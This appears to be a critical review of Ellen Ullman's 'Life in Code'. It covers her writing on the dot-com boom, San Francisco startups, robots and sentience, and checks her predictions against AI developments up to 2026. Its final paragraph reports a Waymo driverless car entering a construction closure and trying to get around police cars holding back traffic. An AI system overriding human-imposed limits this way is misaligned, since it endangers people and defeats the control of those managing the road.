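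Basile supplied the essay's market history, and Ullman added an argument about the stories people tell about markets. Commentators explain each day's prices after the fact, and may cite a rising dollar as the reason prices rose one day and fell another. Two stories caused most of the harm during the boom: that any drop in technology shares was a chance to buy, and that internet companies did not need profits yet. When Ullman asked one founder about his plan for revenue, he answered, "Go IPO!" He planned to live on money from selling shares to the public.

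| Period | Nasdaq index | Ullman's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to mid-1998 | Steady rise | Web browsers opened a real new market |
| July to October 1998 | Down 33% in eleven weeks | The failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management |
| 1998 to 1999 | Doubled | The Federal Reserve made borrowing cheap, and investors looked for higher returns |
| 18 October 1999 to 10 March 2000 | Doubled again | People bought because prices were rising |
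| March 2000 to 10 October 2002 | Down 78% | Investors stopped believing the stories |

The second row partly reverses cause and effect, since shares began falling in July 1998 and the hedge fund's rescue came only in late September. Low interest rates then made big bets on startups look safer to professionals, and lower share prices encouraged everyone else to buy. Venture capitalists invested $105 billion in 2000, about 90 percent of it in technology. Small investors came last, and many kept buying after the March peak because the early crash looked like another dip.

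Ullman calls the boom and crash a massive transfer of wealth from the public to venture capitalists and young founders. People who sold shares near the top did take money from late buyers. But much of the 78% fall was a paper loss for people who had bought early and never sold, and nobody else received it. Ullman gives no figures to separate the paper losses from the transfers. According to an endnote, her social and political interpretations are not necessarily Basile's.

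### The second boom

"Boom Two: A Farewell", dated January 2017, begins with South Park, a scruffy oval park near Ullman's home that had been her refuge since 1996. She returned from a few months away to find it fenced off, dug up and missing most of its trees. A neighborhood association had put a card under people's doors showing the future park with no picnic tables and a forty-story tower behind it. Ullman concluded that the association and the city's planners had colluded with the developers, but an architect's drawing is weak evidence of collusion.

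Her complaint to the planners is better founded. At a 2012 meeting where she was the only member of the public, she told them that the shops in their plans were too big. She had inherited the management of a small office building near Wall Street from her father, and had learned that most of its income came from tiny street-level shops, many run by immigrant families. She wanted San Francisco to have room for such businesses, which she calls "affordable capitalism", but the planners chuckled.

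By 2017 the median rent in San Francisco was nearly $2,900 a month, and private buses took engineers who lived in the city to suburban offices down the peninsula. Ullman wonders whether such residents need neighborhood shops at all, when deliveries pile up outside their doors. She returns to a question she raised in 1998, about who carries the boxes. When UPS drivers went on strike in 1997, business customers who knew them by name directed their anger at the company, and the drivers won. The couriers of 2017 drop off packages without meeting the customers. One man who brought Ullman's groceries worked seventy hours a week and barely got by. If she is right about the strike, this lack of contact also deprives couriers of allies.

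She also went to events where founders pitch to investors. At one of them, 307 people had paid about $22 each, including the presenters, who got two minutes apiece. The audience picked the winner by whooping. Ullman asked Roger King, one of the judges, what the winner would get, and he said, "Nothing." The organizer told her that nearly all winners found funding, and Ullman does not resolve the contradiction. At a smaller event, a man described an app that would scan résumés for cultural fit. When she objected that it would keep hiring the same kind of people, he replied that he was working for the company and not for society.

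Ullman liked a few of the ideas, among them software for reading MRI scans and virtual reality for the blind. She objects to the slogan "Change the world!", which she thinks disguises disruption. Founders break up an existing trade, and the earnings of many drivers, shopkeepers and reporters go to a few investors. In the Tenderloin, San Francisco's roughest district, a startup's chief executive told her he would provide Wi-Fi and reward technology workers for shopping locally. She was impressed until she stepped outside and saw people lying on the sidewalk. He had not mentioned the shelters, food banks and church that already served them.

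The night after Donald Trump's election, Ullman sat through another round of pitches, including one for a resort where employees could work remotely and scuba dive. She traces his rise to 1998. Companies had taught the public to distrust middlemen, even librarians and journalists, and Trump inherited that distrust. Twitter let him bypass editors and expert advisers and speak to everyone at once. In an interview with Kirkus Reviews, Ullman included herself among the builders of the internet who had hoped to do without experts, and said that now "anyone's opinion is valid".

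Ullman grants that Trump won for many reasons, but still calls the link "a direct evolutionary line", which is too strong. Americans' trust in the press had been falling since the 1970s. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter in 2016, so most people heard about Trump's tweets from television and newspapers, the go-betweens he insulted.

In the essay, Ullman proposes political organizing as the answer to all this. She joined the women's march up Fifth Avenue in January 2017, enjoyed it, and hoped the young women there would form coalitions that could survive defeats. She also warned that the boom was deflating and that small investors might again buy too late, but technology shares kept rising for years.

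### Neighbors and nostalgia

"The Party Line" (2015) describes a connection nobody chose. In 1970 Ullman lived in a cold farmhouse outside Ithaca, New York, where several households shared one telephone line. Neighbors shouted at the "darned hippies" to hang up, and she listened in on their calls. One of them was a polite Englishwoman whom Ullman calls Mrs. Richard. One morning Mrs. Richard walked half a mile to introduce herself, because "a neighbor is a neighbor". Later she brought warm milk from her cows, and the students helped with the hay.

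In Ullman's account, people online pick neighbors who think as they do. The Richards and the students would never have picked each other, but the telephone line mostly led to quarrels and eavesdropping, and the friendship began with the walk.

The essay also complicates her defense of go-betweens. The local milk cooperative, a go-between that sold the farmers' milk, decided to collect only from farms with a bulk tank. A tank cost tens of thousands of dollars and took about sixty cows to fill, twice as many as the Richards had, so the cooperative was about to ruin their farm. Ullman and a friend from the Ithaca Video Project filmed the family's plight, but it made no difference. The video camera had thrilled her because it let people make programs without broadcasters or censors, which is a form of disintermediation. She now calls her faith in it "dumb", but she does not say when people are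 better off without a go-between.

Some reviewers found regret in the San Francisco essays. Shelf Awareness writes that Ullman "laments the gentrification" of SOMA, and Publishers Weekly mentions "frustrated rants" about bias and competitiveness in startup culture. Macmillan, her publisher, says the book is not a "nostalgic denial of progress".

The text supports the publisher up to a point. Ullman writes that a city must change or die, and remembers that addicts left needles in the old South Park. When the new park is nearly finished, she reports that it has the benches and picnic tables she had feared it would lack. She admits that people enjoyed the pitch events, and ends by wishing the next generation well. But she examines her own part less closely. Her loft was in a converted printing factory, and agents kept offering her absurd prices for it, yet she writes about gentrification mostly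 as something other people did. She also wants to shake the young people in the cafés out of their "internet dreams" without asking any of them what they think.

Rahel Aima's review for Bookforum is the most critical of the book's manner. Aima finds it more openly political than *Close to the Machine* but less thrilling, and often pedantic. For Aima, the older essays, which must once have seemed prescient, now "read as war stories". Aima praises Ullman's use of disintermediation to explain Trump, and prefers her writing about things close at hand, such as the park and the people who sat in it. That preference seems right to me. The men who drank from paper bags at South Park's lower picnic table kept it through the first boom and the crash, but Ullman did not expect them to get it back after the second boom.

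## Robots, artificial intelligence and the body

In her essays on the internet, Ullman complains that people deal with one another less and less. In "Programming the Post-Human" (2002), she argues that minds come from such interactions. She was answering researchers who hoped to build a post-human, an imagined non-biological, sentient being with greater abilities than people. In April 2000 she had attended a panel at Stanford where the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Ullman did not believe in God or the soul, but she kept muttering that the speakers were missing something. In *Newish interview with Ellen Ullman* (2002), given while she was working on the essay, she said that the definition of "alive and sentient" was much too important to leave to engineers.

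According to Ullman, computer science has described people in three ways: as computers, as ants and as accidents. She traces the first two to *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) by Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Simon described an artifact as a meeting point between its inner workings and its surroundings, and said this also fits living things, since evolution has adapted them to their surroundings. He classed computers and the human mind as "symbol systems", and suggested studying computers as one would study rabbits or chipmunks.

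Ullman finds this circular, because researchers assume the mind is like a computer and then study computers to learn about the mind. It is also historically odd, because engineers built ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate the paths of artillery shells, a job people do slowly and badly. Within twenty-five years, a machine designed to be unlike us had become the model of human thought. But Ullman goes too far when she says Simon redefined life itself as artificial. He claimed only that one kind of description suits both organisms and machines.

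The ants come from a passage in which Simon watches one cross a beach. The ant follows simple rules, but its path is complicated because the beach is. Simon then proposes applying the same idea to human beings. Later roboticists kept the idea of simple agents but mostly ignored the role of the environment. They hoped that intelligence would emerge from huge numbers of simple interactions without anyone designing it.

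Researchers in artificial life, who write programs that copy themselves and adapt, see life on earth as one chance sample of many possible kinds. The biologist Thomas Ray had only two properties on his private list of what defines life, self-replication and open-ended evolution, and a program without a body can have both.

Ullman objects to all three because she thinks researchers mistake the computer for the humans who built it. In the 1970s, when programs were single blocks of instructions working on data, researchers pictured the mind as a central reasoner working on data. By the 1990s, programmers were building software from small objects that send one another messages, and researchers pictured the mind as a crowd of small interacting parts. Ullman's suspicion is a good one, and the habit has continued. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that he and everyone else were "stochastic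 parrots", a term critics use for language models.

But her history is too simple. She herself dates the ant idea to 1969, long before the 1990s fashion that is supposed to explain it. Ideas also travelled from brain science to computing. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based their artificial neurons on brain cells in 1943, before ENIAC was finished, and today's AI descends from that work.

### A body that can die

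In Ullman's own account, intelligence is one of many strategies that evolved to help animals eat, avoid injury and reproduce. She also holds that the body shapes how people think. She relies on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argue that most reasoning is unconscious and draws its metaphors from the body. People understand causes, for example, partly through using their muscles to push things. Hubert Dreyfus's example of the chair is similar, since nobody could sit on one if human knees bent backwards.

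Ullman writes that mammals survive by reading one another. A newborn is helpless, so it has to tell a parent from a stranger and see in a face whether somebody means well. Emotions carry this information. To form alliances, a creature must recognize others as individuals, which gives it the sense that it is an individual too. Ullman says that everything we call consciousness "unwinds from that".

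Ullman first put this argument to Rodney Brooks, the director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, in March 2001. When she asked him whether people are just a set of tricks, he said he thought so, and that he was "just a bunch of tricks" himself. Brooks believed that a person is only molecules obeying physics, and he compared people who resist the idea to those who once refused to accept that they descended from apes. He did not know what consciousness was, and asked her what it was good for. After hearing her answer, he stared at her for a moment and said, "Huh. None of our robots can recognize their own kind."

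Ullman accuses roboticists of disdain for the body, which is a little unfair to Brooks. He made his name by arguing, against Simon's generation, that intelligence needs a body acting in the world. She quotes his *Nature* article "The relationship between matter and life" (2001) as an example of the view that living things are machines. In the same article, Brooks considered whether scientists were missing something fundamental about living systems. He expected the missing element to be something science could describe and engineers could use. Ullman thinks it is the living body itself, which no engineer can replace with another material.

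Cynthia Breazeal, a former student of Brooks, had built Kismet, a robot with floppy ears that drooped when it was "sad". When Ullman pressed her to define "alive", Breazeal asked, "Do you have to go to the bathroom and eat to be alive?" Ullman thought the question showed distaste for the body, but Breazeal disagreed. Ullman later decided that the answer was "Maybe yes". She reasoned that people use the word "hunger" for every kind of desire, and that a creature that never ate would be unable to understand much of human life.

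The bathroom question is a reasonable way to ask which features of life matter, but it makes Breazeal's position sound less generous than it was. She believed that emotions are critical to rational thought and that future robots would have their own needs, such as staying in working order and getting human attention. She also told Ullman that personhood is a status people grant one another and does not depend on being made of carbon. But she added that companies would not sell many robots without emotions, a remark Ullman emphasizes.

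Ullman overstates how much mammals differ from other animals. She says that they are set apart by the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion, and that fish and reptiles cannot recognize one another as mammals do. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen explain in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020) that other vertebrates have versions of the same structures. In 2002, the year of Ullman's essay, the biologist Elizabeth Tibbetts reported that paper wasps tell each other apart by their facial markings. Octopuses mostly live alone, yet British law has recognized them as sentient since 2022. If they are sentient, sentience does not have to begin in social life, though it may still need a body that can die.

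### A real cat and a toy one

After the interview with Brooks, Ullman bought a plastic robot cat from Toys "R" Us as a joke. It whimpered when she ignored it, and she soon found herself getting up to stroke its head. Her real cat, Sadie, sniffed it, found no animal scent and walked away. About an hour later Sadie came over and scratched lightly at Ullman's hand, and Ullman petted her. Sadie's behavior was so like the robot's that Ullman looked her in the eye and asked, "Are you just a trick?"

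"Is Sadie the Cat a Trick?" is Ullman's attempt at an answer. Sadie used to meet her at the door even when the food bowl was full. In the mornings Sadie waited by the desk, next to a heater that was still off, when she could have stayed in the warm bed with Ullman's husband. After a fight, Sadie would not come to the door for two days. Ullman thinks companionship, familiarity and mutual recognition between aging creatures amount to love.

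Ullman's best evidence is behavior that had nothing to do with her. Her cat Sadie sometimes attacked a rug as if tearing at prey, and shouting couldn't interrupt it. "She was not trying to 'trick' me into anything", Ullman writes, because at that moment Ullman did not exist for the cat. This counts against the idea that animals' responses are there to fool one another. But a mechanism can also run without an audience, and Ullman leaves open the possibility that Sadie was only a mechanism.

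The toy is also a problem for her theory. In the earlier essay, machines lack the moment when two creatures recognize each other. Here a cheap toy's whimper got her out of her chair. A person's feeling that somebody is there is therefore poor evidence that somebody is. Ullman is more cautious in this essay, and she keeps noting that the words for what Sadie felt are human words.

### A robot at dinner

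Ullman's *Dining with Robots* (2004) begins with her only programming course, in which the instructor compared a program to a recipe. More than twenty years later, she opened a cookbook by Julia Child to find out what to do with a filet of beef. The recipe was suitable if you had "to entertain important guests in a hurry", and recommended "a good red Bordeaux". Ullman tried to imagine the recipe as a program. It would need explanations of what makes a guest important, what a nice brown looks like, who the Stroganoffs were and why cream curdles, and every explanation would need several more.

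Researchers had met the same difficulty. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be solved within a generation. By 1982 he called it one of the hardest problems in science. He and others had tried to write down human knowledge as facts and rules, but the associations multiplied faster than anyone could list them.

Ullman then imagines a robot as a guest at her own dinner party. It could instantly learn the purpose of every fork, but it could not taste anything. She asks what would please the robot, whereas philosophers usually ask whether a creature can suffer. Her answers are clean electric current, regular patterns and parts that fit any socket. Two days after the party, she finds these pleasures in a supermarket, in rows of identical limes and boxed dinners, and fears that people are becoming robots rather than the reverse.

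Ullman later told Meis that the essay was an attempt to befriend the robot, and that technology has no agency because people create it. This is a useful correction to the essay, which blames long working hours and email for the hurried meals. Frozen dinners had been on sale for half a century by then, and even Child's recipe was meant for cooks in a hurry.

"Memory and Megabytes" (2003) draws a similar contrast between human memory and computer storage. Ullman reads that the brain rebuilds a memory each time it recalls it. Her old laptops keep every miserable draft and unsent letter unchanged, so she copies almost nothing to her new laptop.

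### What machines can do in 2026

Ullman uses "sentience" to mean intelligence, selfhood and feeling, so these essays mix claims about what machines could do with claims about what they could experience. Several of the claims about ability have turned out to be wrong.

A chatbot can now explain Child's recipe, including the guests, the curdling and the Stroganoffs, and can suggest a Bordeaux. Dreyfus and Ullman were right that programmers would never write down all the associations, but they didn't have to, because language models learned them from enormous amounts of text. A defender of embodiment can argue that the models still depend on bodily experience, since people with bodies wrote that text. Even so, a machine can use the knowledge without having a body of its own. Lakoff even argued that mathematics grows out of bodily experience, but systems without bodies now prove theorems that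 mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

"Programming the Post-Human" opens with a 2002 workshop on automatic tests that distinguish people from software. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told the model GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Ullman already considered the Turing test a circus stunt, so the result would not have changed her mind about sentience.

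She also argued that complex software does not organize itself and, left alone, soon runs "amok" until a programmer steps in. AI can now often make the repair, and some code improves through a kind of selection, a process she thought could not explain artificial life. In AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to programs, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions are developed further. One resulting program, a rule for scheduling jobs in data centers, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. In *Complexity and Creativity in Software Engineering*, a talk to software engineers, Mortimer (2026) recommends replacing line-by-line review with detailed tests and self-healing systems.

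However, people still choose the goal and write many of the tests. AlphaEvolve's programs also do not struggle to survive, since losing does not harm them. Ullman was wrong about what selection could do for software, but selection has not given programs the fear of death that she thought mattered.

Her essay ends by comparing a simulated mind to a simulated hurricane. She writes that weather models get "chancy" at three days and fail at ten, and that people watch hurricanes rather than predict them. This was too pessimistic even in 2002, when American forecasters had been publishing three-day hurricane tracks for decades. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024) describes GenCast, an AI model that forecasts fifteen days ahead and beat the leading conventional system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a newer model's five-day forecasts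 of cyclone positions were, on average, about 140 kilometers more accurate than those of the same conventional system. Forecasts are still less accurate further ahead, because small errors in the starting conditions grow.

The comparison would prove little even if the forecasts had stayed poor. Predicting what a particular hurricane will do is harder than simulating a storm that behaves like a hurricane, and building a mind requires only the equivalent of the simulation. GenCast also learned from records of past weather, not from the equations of physics. That fits Hofstadter's remark that "you don't have to understand thought to make a mind," which Ullman dismissed as wishful.

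### Whether a machine can feel

None of these results settles Ullman's question about Kismet, whether a creature that cannot be hurt can be afraid. The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a fuller version of her view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Seth argues that people expect intelligent machines to be conscious because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans, although neither guarantees the other. The same program can run on different hardware, but nobody can cleanly separate a brain's activity from its cells, which change as they work and have to keep themselves alive. Seth thinks the brain's most basic predictions are about the state of the body, and that feelings grow out of the effort to keep the body alive. He considers current kinds of AI unlikely to be conscious, but finds consciousness more plausible in systems that become more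 like living things.

Seth's version doesn't depend on mammals or social life, so the wasps and octopuses are not counterexamples to it. The hurricane example also fits his version better. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, and Seth thinks a simulated brain may lack consciousness in the same way.

Functionalists reply that a mind depends on what a system does, whatever its material, just as an artificial kidney that filters blood does a kidney's job. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, defends this position in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He holds that life itself is a kind of computation, since a cell copies itself by following instructions stored in its DNA. In one of his team's experiments, thousands of short random programs ran in pairs and could overwrite each other, and self-copying programs appeared that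 no one had written. Agüera y Arcas also thinks, much as Ullman does, that minds developed by predicting other minds and that a sense of self comes from turning the same skill inwards. He sees no reason why a machine could not do the same.

The disagreement is about whether consciousness resembles filtering blood, which any suitable device can do, or getting wet, which a simulation cannot cause. No experiment has settled it. Ullman's answer to Brooks helps the functionalists, because she told him that consciousness is useful for telling individuals apart, and phones can now do that by recognizing faces. Her argument about mortality is harder for them to answer, because a program with a backup copy has nothing comparable to lose.

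### Learning machines and driverless cars

The only endnote to "Programming the Post-Human" is about the 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue. In it, Ullman writes that Kasparov saw a mind in the machine because he had projected one onto it. She does not mention AlphaGo, the learning program that had beaten two of the world's best Go players by the time the book came out.

Gregory McNamee, who interviewed Ullman for Kirkus Reviews, writes that "machines that learn" trouble her. Her example was the car, which she called a robot that makes too many decisions, so she had bought the oldest and least complicated one she could find. In a 2017 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's radio show, she named machine learning as a danger. She described it as "programs that write programs that write programs", until the original authors may not know what is happening.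 She also worried that automation was reaching programming itself.

In Lebkowsky and Ullman's *Ellen Ullman, Life in Code* (2017), a public discussion on the WELL, an early online community, Ullman listed medical procedures, stock markets and dating among the things algorithms decide, and wrote that people were losing "agency". Her description of a chain of programs writing other programs is misleading as an account of machine learning at the time. People usually wrote one training program, which adjusted millions of numbers to fit examples. But her worry was sound, because nobody could read those numbers and say how the system reached a decision. Her description has become more accurate now that AI writes so much code.

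Ullman returned to the subject the next year, when Smith (2018) interviewed her for the *Guardian* article *Franken-algorithms* after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Ullman says in the article, as archived by the AI Incident Database, that software goes into "a code universe which no one can fully understand". In 2002 she had counted on a person to step in when software failed, but when the car's computer handed control back to its human operator, the operator was not paying attention and did not step in.

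Ullman's most testable forecast was also about driverless cars. In Casey Johnston's *Ellen Ullman's Life in Code*, Ullman said that Uber's drivers were stand-ins until such cars replaced them. In October 2017, she wrote on the WELL that the cars would come, "but not soon on a mass basis". Cities would have to paint fresh lane markings and supply live data on road work, and rival manufacturers' cars would have to communicate through a common standard. She added that good drivers "read" other drivers and can tell when somebody is about to cut in.

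"Not soon" was right for several years. Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Fortune*'s "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans" (November 2026), and the company reached that number without the common standard. By Waymo's analysis, its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Road work still causes problems. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic.
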